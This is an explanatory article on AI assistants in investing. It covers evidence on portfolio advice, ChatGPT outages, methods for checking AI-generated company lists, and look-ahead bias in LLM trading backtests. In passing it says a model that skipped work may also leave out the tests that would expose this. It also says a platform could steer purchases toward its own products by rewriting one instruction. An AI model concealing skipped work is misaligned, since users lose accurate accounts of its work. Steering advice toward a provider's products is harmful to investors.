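Experiments can show that people are open to bad advice, but not how often they get it from the assistants they use. Baldinger could examine this directly because her data link what investors asked, what the assistant answered and what the investors then bought. The data come from Mezzi, a wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, describes 70,000 pairs of questions and answers, along with several years of records from the investors' brokerage and retirement accounts.

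Baldinger saw three possibilities. The assistant might pass on the standard advice to spread money widely. It might lead people to hold riskier portfolios, either by making individual companies easier to research or by making people more confident in their ability to pick shares. Or it might agree with whatever they already planned to do and change nothing.

She found that the assistant moved people towards index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index. Index funds' share of new purchases rose by 7.6 percentage points, from about 33% to about 41%. The change appeared in the month people began using the assistant and was still there nine months later. People also bought funds with lower fees.

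Baldinger reached that figure using staggered difference-in-differences, which makes use of the fact that investors began using the assistant at different times. If one investor starts in March and another in September, the method compares the change in the first investor's purchases with the change in the second's over the months between. A fall in the market that pushes everyone towards index funds affects both investors, so it cancels out. The method assumes that the two investors' purchases would otherwise have moved in parallel, and Gupta reports that they showed no diverging trend beforehand.

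The assistant's recommendations probably changed what users bought. In December 2025, the platform rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage recommendations of specific securities, and it reversed the change in January 2026. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. Index funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions applied and fell by 8 points afterwards. People may start asking an assistant about their portfolio when they have already decided to tidy it up and would have bought index funds anyway, but this is less likely to explain the rise and fall because users didn't choose when the instructions changed.

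Baldinger estimates the benefit using *return loss*, the expected return that investors give up by spreading their money too narrowly for the risk they take. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, or about $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio. For those with the least diversified portfolios, it fell by 1.01 points. These are expected gains calculated from the holdings, not realized profits. Baldinger didn't have to wait a decade to estimate them because a researcher can see that a portfolio is too concentrated long before its results arrive.

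Mezzi's users may not be typical. They had chosen a wealth management platform and linked their accounts to it, which suggests an interest in managing their money as a whole. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot to pick a winning stock may want something different. Mezzi also gave its assistant access to each user's holdings, and investors followed advice more often when it discussed those holdings in detail. A chatbot without access to a person's portfolio may be less persuasive. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in it.

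Gupta says that within ten trading days, these investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying, although some would have bought anyway. The persuasion that helped them could also hurt them, because a company that can shift its customers' purchases by rewriting one instruction could shift those purchases towards its own expensive products. De Silva, who has studied the financial advice that models give, raised this concern with Stanford's business school. He found that models often named particular Vanguard or Fidelity index funds that users hadn't asked about. He considers those suggestions reasonable but notes that the models' designers may have an incentive to promote certain products.

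### When ChatGPT goes down

Gupta also worries that assistants give everyone the same answer. One Vanguard fund that covers the whole American stock market received 54% of the recommendations in Baldinger's data, though it held 16% of the assets in its category. Such crowding is fairly harmless when the fund owns thousands of companies, but it could be costly if investors crowded into or out of a single share.

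ChatGPT outages offer a way to study how investors act on its analysis, because many of them lose access to it at once and without warning. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examined 21 outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared trading during an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, and they made 6.3% fewer trades.

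Disagreement about individual shares increased during ChatGPT outages. The study infers this from unusual trading volume, assuming that people trade more when they disagree. Different companies' shares also moved together less. Price swings shrank by 9% overall, with the market-wide part shrinking by 27.5% and the company-specific part by 12.1%. This pattern suggests that private investors think more alike when ChatGPT is working. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) gives more direct evidence of this. Soon after ChatGPT's release, private investors' trades began to match its interpretation of companies' earnings calls, and the match almost disappeared during outages.

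When investors hold similar opinions, their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. Suppose 1,000 investors misjudge a company independently, half too favourably and half too harshly. Their purchases and sales roughly balance, so the price hardly moves. If all 1,000 rely on the same model, and its analysis omits a lawsuit against the company, they will tend to buy together and push the price up. Each may then take the rising price as evidence that they were right. As with the agreement between models described earlier, 1,000 similar opinions may contain little more information than one.

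It is less clear that investors who follow ChatGPT are making a mistake. On ordinary days, when private investors sold a share heavily, its price kept falling for some minutes and then tended to recover over the next three to five days, which is consistent with an overreaction. Purchases showed no such reversal. The pattern for sales changed during ChatGPT outages, which is the evidence that ChatGPT contributes to it. That change narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the study's main test, but meets it in a finer test that removes some other explanations.

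The other outage study, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces, is more favourable to ChatGPT. Both studies found that each trade moved prices less during outages. Xiaoxue He interprets this to mean that markets work more smoothly without ChatGPT, perhaps because it discourages private investors from buying when others sell. The other researchers take the same finding as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run.

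Both may be partly right, since a widely used model can spread both useful information and its own errors. Neither outage study can determine how much of each the model spreads without records of what investors asked and the answers they read. He acknowledges that the data contain no prompts, answers or individual accounts, and that some investors may have switched to another chatbot during the outages.

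How readers respond to AI-written analysis seems to depend on where people share it. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) used detection software to find probable AI writing on two investment sites. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article, contributors used AI more when they wrote about companies with little news coverage. After AI-written articles, readers disagreed less in the comments, and very positive articles preceded a gain of 0.35 percentage points over the following week, with no later reversal. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with no review before publication, AI use rose after bursts of buying by private investors. Commenters picked up the mood of AI-written posts, and larger price swings followed. These findings don't prove that AI writing caused what came after it, but they do show that readers can converge on an opinion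 either because they have learned something or only because they have picked up the mood of what they read.

### Better habits or better companies

An assistant that improves someone's ordinary portfolio habits, such as spreading money widely and avoiding high fees, won't necessarily help them select companies. Those habits have long been standard textbook advice, so the assistant only has to repeat it and persuade people to follow it. Baldinger's study is good evidence that an assistant can do both, at least for people like Mezzi's users.

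A language model can help an investor with the work that leads up to choosing a company. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises a December 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues on what people learn from earnings calls. Compared with reading the raw transcripts, reading AI summaries written for the reader's level of knowledge made forecasts of the next year's earnings 18% more accurate among sophisticated readers and 7% more accurate among the others. These gains are useful, but a better earnings forecast doesn't always lead to a better investment, because the share price may already reflect the earnings that other investors expect.

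For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected share recommendations from several models every day. The results looked nothing like Baldinger's. The models proposed undiversified portfolios, chosen mainly by how much media attention each company received, and these portfolios earned no statistically significant alpha.

The wording of a request may therefore matter more than the choice of model. In Baldinger's data, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds when investors didn't mention a particular security. An investor who asks what to do with her savings will probably hear about index funds, while one who asks for ten promising shares will probably get ten famous companies. The invented fund has asked for start-ups, and standard advice about diversification can't help it decide whether the maker of leak detectors belongs on the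 list.

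## Checking a list before committing money

The invented fund can check much of what the model wrote about the 20 companies before choosing ten of them. The steps below are ordered roughly from least work to most, so that the fund can drop a bad entry before anyone spends a day on it. The results for the fund's list are also invented.

### Split each entry into statements

An entry can be mostly true even if the one sentence that justifies the investment is false. The fund therefore splits each entry into separate statements and notes when it can check each one. The entry for the leak-detector company contained seven statements, of which the fund can check three today, two in the coming months and two at the end. If the other entries are similar, the list contains 140 statements, and the fund can check 60 of them now.

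A sentence such as "the regulator tightened its targets, so the utility bought the detectors" needs three lines, one for each event and one for the claim that the first caused the second. The fund also marks any statement that would rule a company out if it proved false. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), which tests models on the work of junior financial analysts, similarly labels some facts in each question as dealbreakers, and an answer that gets one wrong scores zero.

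The model can do part of the checking. Cunningham (2025) recommends in *LLM verification* asking for an answer along with a way to verify it, much as programmers ask for a program and a set of tests. But a model that skipped work may also leave out the tests that would expose this, so the fund should add its own questions and ask the same ones about all 20 companies.

Forecasts stay on the sheet with a date beside them, even when they look precise. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, revenue forecasts in AI-written reports on large American companies were off by 19% to 25% on average, compared with 11% for one firm's professional analysts.

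### Open the cited page

A link that a model gives as a source may not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025 gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% didn't open. Between 3% and 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When three models had access to a link-checking tool, the share of their links that were dead fell below 1%. The archive test is less reliable for start-ups, since the archive may never have copied a small company's website.

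A model's citation is much more likely to lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim than to a page that doesn't exist. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with web search, then had a judging model compare each cited claim with the page behind it. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. Among these models, the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

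Many of the unsupported claims may still be true. The judge failed a claim if the linked page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left it uncertain. When a link came at the end of a passage, the method applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The scores are therefore a harsh measure of whether claims are true, but a fairer measure of how often a reader who clicks on a link will find the sentence confirmed.

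Allowing more searches left the models' claims less well supported. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two uses of its search tools, its sources supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The fund should therefore not assume that the most heavily researched report is the best sourced.

Results have been somewhat better for investment reports, at least those on large companies. *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that cited pages supported 86% of the claims from OpenAI's 2025 research agent, 76% from Perplexity's, 70% from Gemini's and 53% from Grok's. For all four agents, the pages supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones. On a general test in 2025, the same agents had citation scores of 78%, 90%, 81% and 84%, which put OpenAI's last instead of first. Newer models have since replaced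 all four. Published rates are therefore a weak guide to the fund's own list, but the fund can measure the rate directly on its 60 statements.

The fund can also make the model's job easier by giving it one document at a time. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, in which several models pass notes to one another. The parts that summarised a single document made errors in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's system, the part that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%. The fund therefore also asks the model for the exact passage that supports the statement, and has a person read it.

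Suppose the cited pages support 45 of the 60 statements. Someone looks for other evidence on the remaining 15, confirms ten, and can't confirm four. The last statement is false because the hospital "contract" it describes was a free trial, so that company comes off the list.

### Check what went into the sums

A statement can cite the right page but give the wrong figure from it. How often this happens depends on the task. In the June 2026 edition of Vals AI's test, the best models scored above 70% on summarising filings and extracting figures from them, but no language model scored above 23% on building a financial model or on comparing the prices paid in past acquisitions. For a newer version of the test, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the best model on 19 November 2026, with an overall score of 69%. Each question cost about $5 and took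 about three and a half minutes.

Longer assignments are harder. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 set-ups of AI models on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task came with a folder of about 19 files, some of which contradicted each other. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the experts' criteria, though the next three were too close to separate statistically. *FrontierFinance* (Yuhao Zhang, 2026) reports similar scores on a test that follows an investor's whole workflow. A system from Samaya AI, which built the test, scored 56.0%, and the best general model scored 49.2%. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on *DeepFinance* but 31st on the Vals AI leaderboard, so a high rank on one of these tests is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the next task.

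The kind of error matters more to the fund than the scores. Hahn and colleagues found that models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In one task, they correctly applied the payment rules for a drug royalty to a sales forecast that left out an entire sales channel. In another, moving the closing date of an acquisition would have cut the price by $1.25 million. Every attempt by the leading models missed the saving, even though several had found the clause that let the buyer choose the date. Redoing the arithmetic would catch neither mistake, so the fund has to check where each number came from and whether anything the model found should have changed its conclusion.

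### Look the company up

A British fund would search Companies House, the official register of companies. The register shows when a company was formed, who its directors are, who holds more than a quarter of its shares or votes, whether a lender has a claim on its assets, and what accounts it has filed. The fund should search by company number, since a model can easily merge two companies with similar names into one convincing entry.

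Company registers don't always show revenue. Small British companies have been able to leave their profit and loss account out of their public filings, and most private American companies publish no accounts at all. When revenue is missing, the fund has to ask the company for its own accounts and compare them with bank statements and signed contracts. Companies also write their own filings, which are better evidence than a blog post mainly because directors can face penalties for false ones.

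Here the fund finds that one of the 19 remaining companies closed in the spring and that another belongs to a large group and isn't seeking investors, so it takes both off the list. The leak-detector company was formed in 2023, as its entry said, but the entry didn't mention that a lender has a claim over everything the company owns. This isn't a reason to refuse the company, but it would matter a great deal if the company failed, because the lender would get its money back before the shareholders.

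### Ask again in other words

The fund next rewords its original request nine ways and sends each version in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off. One version drops the word "promising", another asks for companies to avoid and then for the rest, and none reveals what the partners like. The fund then counts how many of the ten lists each company appears on.

If the model were drawing 20 names at random from 400 suitable companies, each company would have a 5% chance of appearing on any one list. A company on the original list would appear on the other nine about 0.45 times on average. Suppose eight of the original names appear on at least eight of the ten lists, and five appear only on the first. Chance can't explain why the eight recur so often. The five were listed because of the wording or luck, and a differently worded request would have given the fund a different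 five.

This shows that the model is consistent about the eight, but it may still be wrong about them, because the biases described earlier can produce the same answer every time. The count is therefore most useful for finding weak entries, such as the five, and shouldn't make the fund much more confident in the eight.

### Ask for the case against

Hahn and colleagues found that models had difficulty challenging an assumption in the material unless someone explicitly told them to. So for each company, the fund asks the model for the strongest reasons an informed investor would refuse to invest, with a source for each.

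The model will produce a case against any company, good or bad, so having one isn't evidence against the company. The fund breaks the objections into statements and checks them like the rest. For the leak-detector company, the model now finds a German manufacturer of water meters that sells a similar device. In the original entry, the same model had written that there was no comparable rival. The answers differ because this time it was asked for a case against the company.

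A separate model can then review the entries. It needs the source documents as well as the write-up, because a misleading write-up can mislead the reviewer too. It also needs a list of named faults to look for:

- the page doesn't support the statement
- the figure is out of date
- the entry treats two events as cause and effect without evidence
- the same document contains a warning that the entry leaves out
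- the reason would fit any company in the industry

Reviewing models are useful but unreliable. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that compares two research reports, links their differences to passages in each and checks the important claims. It agreed with people about which report was better, or whether they tied, in 69 of 80 cases. In a second test, it judged 119 controlled revisions, where researchers had changed a report and people had confirmed the effect on its quality. It scored 64.2% on a measure that gives equal weight to each possible verdict, compared with 37.8% for scoring each report separately. This is a good reason to show a reviewer two entries side by side instead of asking for a mark out of ten.

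Automated reviewers vary widely in how often they agree with experts. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, GPT-5 agreed with specialists' grades on 80% of pairs of investment reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31%. The automatic checker that Hirsch and colleagues used to find citation errors matched people's verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. In *Frontier Financial Judgement*, Harris (2026) asked models to judge whether news might move a company's share price. The best model matched all of the professional analysts' labels in 52.4% of cases. Estimated false-positive rates ranged from about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

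If a reviewer raised false alarms at similar rates on 50 sound statements, the fund would waste time on 16 of them at the higher rate and at most one at the lower rate. The fund can test the reviewer by planting a few errors, such as a changed date or a customer that doesn't exist, and counting how many the model catches and how many sound statements it flags. Passing this test doesn't make the reviewer independent, since models tend to share errors, and both models may miss a fault that nobody named or planted.

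Suppose the objections and the review remove three more companies, leaving 14. One company's founder is in a lawsuit over who owns its software, and the other two have lost their main customers.

### Compare the list with a random draw

Every check so far has looked only at the chosen companies. "The market is growing" may be true of the leak-detector company, but if it is equally true of every business that sells to water utilities, it is no reason to prefer this one.

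To find out, the fund takes companies from the register with the same industry codes and years of formation as the 20 on the list. It removes those that aren't trading or seeking investment, because a model would never have suggested them, and draws 20 of the rest at random. It has the model write an entry for each in the original format, hides the names, and mixes the new entries with the original 20. The fund includes companies it has since removed from the list, because it is testing how the model chose. A colleague who hasn't seen the list reads all 40 entries and judges whether the model picked each company.

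Guessing would get about 20 right. A score of 23 is no evidence of a difference, since guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. It would reach 26 or more only about 4% of the time. In the invented example, the colleague gets 23. Nearly all the entries mention a growing market and an experienced team, and nine of the chosen companies have a paying customer, against seven of the others. The model can evidently write a good case for whatever company it is given, and the reasons on the original list don't explain why these 20 are on it.

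A score of 35 would have been more encouraging, but it would show only that the chosen companies look different, perhaps because they have better publicists. If the difference were something simple, such as a signed contract, the fund could search for that directly and include companies the model had left out.

### Count the hours

The fund records its time, because an investor who spends a month checking a list may have saved nothing by generating it.

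| Step | Hours | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| Split 20 entries into statements | 5 | 20 |
| Open the sources, check the inputs and chase the gaps | 10 | 19 |
| Registers, accounts and contracts | 10 | 17 |
| Nine reworded requests | 3 | 17 |
| The case against, and the review | 17 | 14 |
| The random draw | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 60 | 14 |

At £60 an hour, this costs £3,600, or 0.36% of the £1 million. It is a light check. If each of ten companies took as long as the average task in *DeepFinance*, the work would take 271 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one person. Even grading a finished report took each expert tens of hours for *Deep FinResearch Bench*.

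The fund should set its limits before it starts, when it isn't yet attached to any of the names. It stops work on a company as soon as a dealbreaker claim proves false. If more than, say, a third of the sources fail to support the statements they're cited for, it throws out the whole list, because repairing it would take longer than doing the search properly. Otherwise it stops when no further result could change its choice. Another week of reading wouldn't settle whether the leak-detector company will lead its market in eight years.

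### Is checking easier than producing?

The procedure assumes that checking the model's work takes less effort than doing it. People who think about AI disagree about how often this is true.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from tasks that are much quicker to check than to solve, such as sudoku. Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, because training works best where many attempts can be checked quickly. A task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good answer is, they can check an answer within seconds, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

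Wei describes some tasks that are harder to check than to do, and two of them closely match the fund's situation. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Checking the factual statements in a generated list is like fact-checking the essay, and checking its recommendation is like testing the diet.

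Preparation can make checking easier. In Wei's example, an answer key makes a difficult mathematics problem trivial to mark. The fund can't write an answer key for a question about the future, but before it sees the list, it can define success and choose its dealbreakers and comparison companies. These steps take less work the next time.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, is much more pessimistic about delegating work to experts or machines. He expects that a close study of almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard, the chair or the refrigerator, would reveal a fault that makes his life worse. A badly placed screen, for example, gives its owner a sore neck, but it takes some investigation to connect the two. Buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward a better product, so manufacturers have little reason to make one. He expects work that people delegate to AI to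 go wrong in the same way.

A buyer can tell whether a chair is comfortable far more easily than he can build one, and Wentworth accepts that almost anything has some properties that are easy to check. But he argues that these rarely include everything the buyer cares about, so a supplier can satisfy the easy ones while failing on the rest.

Both are right, but about different statements in the fund's list. A clerk can confirm in minutes that a company exists, and someone with the contract can confirm that a utility pays for the company's detectors. Finding that company among several hundred might have taken weeks, so the fund saves effort there. But the prediction that the company will prosper is as hard to check as it was to make, since an investor who could tell by reading it whether it was right wouldn't have needed the model.

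Cunningham suggests that language models may turn out to be relatively better referees than authors. If so, checking will get easier, but unevenly. He separates properties that people can judge for themselves from those that depend on facts about the world, which are harder to verify. Better referees should help the fund a great deal in checking whether an entry is consistent and whether its source supports it, but they can't check it against results that don't exist yet, such as the accounts for 2034.

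The 14 companies that passed the checks exist, own what they say they own and have the customers they claim. The fund has avoided a closed company, a false contract and a lawsuit, which easily justified the 60 hours of checking. It still doesn't know whether companies like these succeed more often than others. If the base rate among sound, trading companies is 10% and the model's reasons have nothing to do with success, ten of the 14 will contain one success on average, the same as ten sound companies drawn from the register. To find out whether the model's choices do better than that, the fund needs a record of what happened to companies the model chose before, because further reading of the entries can't show it.

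## Judging a model by its record on listed shares

A model's record is easiest to get for listed shares, because their daily prices are public and go back decades. An investor can run a *backtest*, which replays past markets to work out what a method would have earned. A backtest of the shares a model would have chosen in 2015 can give ten years of results the same day.

A backtest program steps through past dates. On each date, it shows the model the prices and news up to that point, requests orders and fills them at the historical price. At the end, it compares the portfolio's return with the market's. The comparison is only useful if the model chose each order without information from after that date. Otherwise, the backtest suffers from *look-ahead bias*. The later information can come in through the news, the list of shares or the model itself.

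### Headlines that arrive too early

American companies often publish their results after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. A database that matches news to prices by calendar date pairs a headline from 4.05 p.m. with that day's closing price. A backtest using this database can then buy at the closing price on news that wasn't yet public, and profit from the overnight jump in price.

To find out how much this matters, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that needs no language model. It buys a share for one day after a headline says the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. On data from January to November 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. When Wang released each headline at its publication time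 and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

The gap came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per trade when they were joined by date, but lost 8.3 when they were replayed by publication time. An investor who saw only the version joined by date would have invested using a rule that loses money.

### Companies that were always going to survive

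Researchers often run backtests on today's best-known companies, which are well known partly because they did well during the test period. Wang's own list of 56 large American companies has this flaw, and Wang measures it. A portfolio split equally among all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. A model choosing at random from that list would probably have beaten the market. The problem is worse in databases of start-ups.

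### What the model remembers

Even if an investor fixes the dates and the list of companies, the model may have been trained on text that reports what happened. The training text ends at a date called the *training cutoff*. If the cutoff is in 2024, that text includes thousands of articles about which shares rose in 2020.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500 on each trading day since 1990, giving it only the date. Its answers were off by an average of 0.61% for days before its knowledge cutoff in October 2023 and 16.87% for later days. Its recall of share prices was better for famous companies than for obscure ones. For month-end prices over the decade before the cutoff, its answers were off by about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth.

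The model can usually tell when old news was published, even with the dates removed. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed it a day's front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal without a date, it named the correct month and year 90% of the time.

Memory can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. A model trained on text about the 2008 crash may rate a cheerful 2007 article about housing as more worrying than a reader would have at the time. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues summarise, a model given companies' earnings calls from 2019 listed COVID-19 among the risks.

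Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, investors can't measure how well a model forecasts from its results on events before its training cutoff. A correct forecast may come from skill or from memory. A wrong forecast isn't conclusive either, because the model may have memorized the outcome but reproduced what people believed at the time. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, because an investor can't check whether it did.

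The researchers told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked how fast the American economy had grown in each quarter. When the limit appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, the model still judged correctly for 98% of the later quarters whether growth had exceeded 2.5%. When the question itself repeated the limit, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, though it still had the information.

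### Testing whether memory affects a forecast

A model might retain an outcome from its training text without using it in a forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) presents a test for whether a model uses such outcomes and applies it to Llama 3.3 70B, whose training text ends in December 2023.

Gao and colleagues first measured how much the model had memorized. They gave it a company's name and a date and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. A model assigns a probability to each word it could write next, so they added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a memory score between 0 and 1. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

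In a separate request, they showed the model a news headline and asked whether it was good, neutral or bad for the share, which they scored as 1, 0 or −1. They had 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted this equation to the next day's returns:

return = company + day + a × headline score + b × memory score + c × (headline score × memory score) + error

- *Company* and *day* allow for a company whose shares usually do well and for a day on which the whole market moves.
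- *a* is the extra return that goes with a headline one step better, when the model remembers nothing about the day.
- *b* picks up any tendency for remembered days to have higher or lower returns, whatever the headline.
- *c* is the amount by which the headline score becomes more accurate as a guide to returns when the model remembers the day.
- *Error* is whatever the other terms don't explain.

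If the model judged each headline only on its content, its memory of the day wouldn't matter and *c* would be about zero. Gao and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.141 and *c* at 0.162. A headline rated one step better was associated with an extra return of 0.14 percentage points when the model had no memory of the day, and 0.30 points when its recall was certain. The estimate of *c* was 3.64 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

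In a repeat of the test on headlines from 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the memory score fell almost to zero. Each one-step increase in the headline score still predicted a next-day return 0.44 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that a language model can extract something useful from news it has never seen.

The test can show that memory is inflating a forecast but not by how much, so it can't be used to correct an inflated backtest. A positive *c* could also have another cause. Models memorize dramatic days best, and on those days a good headline may go with an unusually large return even if the model isn't using its memory. The 2024 data can't settle which explanation is right, because the memory score barely varied, which left almost nothing from which to estimate *c*.

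### What the remedies leave open

An investor can remove companies' names from the material before the model reads it, but the model may still recognise the companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stripped names, places, dates and numbers from earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It recognised 66% of calls from large companies overall and 31% from small ones. It once named the furniture maker Ethan Allen, with the right quarter and year, from a passage about design centres and a delayed order.

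Masking works better on short texts. From a single masked headline, the model could name only 7.5% of the largest companies. But memory may still affect a model's answer when it can't name the company. Removing company names also led to better returns in a study of GPT-3.5 summarised by Ren and colleagues, apparently because the model's general associations with a company had interfered with its reading of the news. A change in returns after masking is therefore hard to interpret.

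Some researchers train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Ren and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for one such family, ChronoGPT-Instruct, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe rate divided by how much the return varies. This implies that at least 62% of the first ordinary model's apparent ability was genuine, and at least 54% of the second's.

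*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared ordinary models with commercial ones whose knowledge is meant to stop in January 2020. All of them traded the same five technology shares. DeepSeek 3.2, an ordinary model, beat a strategy of simply holding the shares by 20.7 percentage points over six months of 2021, which its training text covered, but trailed it by 1.0 point in the second half of 2024. The largest restricted model beat the holding strategy by 6.0 points in the first period and 7.3 in the second. This contrast fits the explanation that DeepSeek did well in 2021 because it remembered what had happened, but two half-years and five shares are very little evidence. Testing a restricted model also doesn't show how well an ordinary model would perform, and the investor will probably end up using an ordinary one.

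**Adjusting the output.** Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to subtract the memory while the model is writing. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice for each word. One run sees the financial data, and the other sees only the company and date, with an instruction to recall what happened. Each run gives every possible next word a score, and FinCAD combines them:

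adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Here α (unrelated to alpha, the measure of return) sets how much to subtract. It rises when the model is more confident about a company for a particular date than it usually is, and falls to zero when it isn't.

Qwen2.5-14B, a small Chinese model, turned $100,000 into about $1.09 million by trading Nvidia from 2010 to 2020. With FinCAD it made $237,000. FinCAD didn't change the model's result for Nvidia in 2025, after the model's cutoff. Across 11 models, FinCAD raised the average rank correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings from 0.78 to 0.85. Masking names lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later events lowered it to 0.48.

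A lower return isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because FinCAD may remove some sound judgement along with the memory, and nobody knows what the model would have earned without knowing the future. Li and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and the method needs scores for each word, which ordinary chatbot users never see.

The cleanest remedy is to test a model on events after its training cutoff, because its training text can't contain the results. According to Ren and colleagues, one study found that the Sharpe ratios of AI trading programs fell by 51% to 62% when the test period moved past the cutoff, though a change in the market could explain some of the drop. Another study in their survey found that the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the date their developers gave, so a test that starts after the stated date is still safe.

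The drawback is that an investor who wants a clean record of the model they are using still has to wait years for results. A model released this autumn has very little history after its cutoff, and by the time three years have built up, the developer will have replaced it.

### What 18 studies reported

Published claims that language models beat the market mostly come from backtests, so their value depends on how carefully the researchers closed these gaps. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks 18 well-known papers against six threats. It leaves out papers to which a threat doesn't apply, such as proposals with no trading results.

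| Threat | What a paper had to document | Papers assessed | Fully documented | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When each kind of information became available, and when orders were filled | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Model memory | Each model's cutoff relative to the test, or another control | 16 | 0 | 11 |
| Choice of shares | How and when the researchers chose them, and what happened to companies that disappeared | 14 | 0 | 3 |
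| Costs | Commission and at least one other cost | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Choice of settings | A correction for picking the best version, and at least three complete runs | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Market conditions | Separate results for at least two kinds of period | 14 | 4 | 2 |

The count of four in the last row comes from the review's text. The review's table gives six because it includes two papers that the text rates as only partly adequate.

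Some systems were set up using information from the test period. FinCon considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined, so a company that dropped out of the news during the test was less likely to qualify. FinMem's risk setting was selected because it had earned the most during the test. Costs can matter just as much. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once costs were included.

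The reviewers' counts from the 18 papers show that a reader can't rule out the ordinary explanations for a good result. Eight of the ten papers that used real market prices and gave full dates had no continuous test as long as a year. The counts can't show how much of the reported profit was false, or how common these gaps are in the field as a whole, because the reviewers picked the papers by hand and didn't rerun any of the systems.

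### A backtest with the gaps mostly closed

Wang built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to avoid these problems. It covers a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash with a rebound (2020). It tests a trading agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to buy and sell. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, market indicators and headlines published before the close. It can hold shares in up to ten of the 56 companies and keep the rest of its money in cash. Orders go through at the next opening price, and the backtest includes trading costs.

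The models went through each period both with real names and with names, dates and price levels disguised. To look for leaks of later information, Wang's software replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then checked that nothing the model had seen before that day changed. Wang also planted 48 leaks. The check caught all of them when the agent made a decision on the chosen day, but missed some when it didn't.

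Wang ran six small and mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta 91 times in total. To separate skill from exposure, Wang compared each run's daily returns with those of four investments that anyone can buy without choosing companies: the whole market, small companies, fast-growing companies, and shares that have recently risen. Alpha is the part of the return that these four don't explain.

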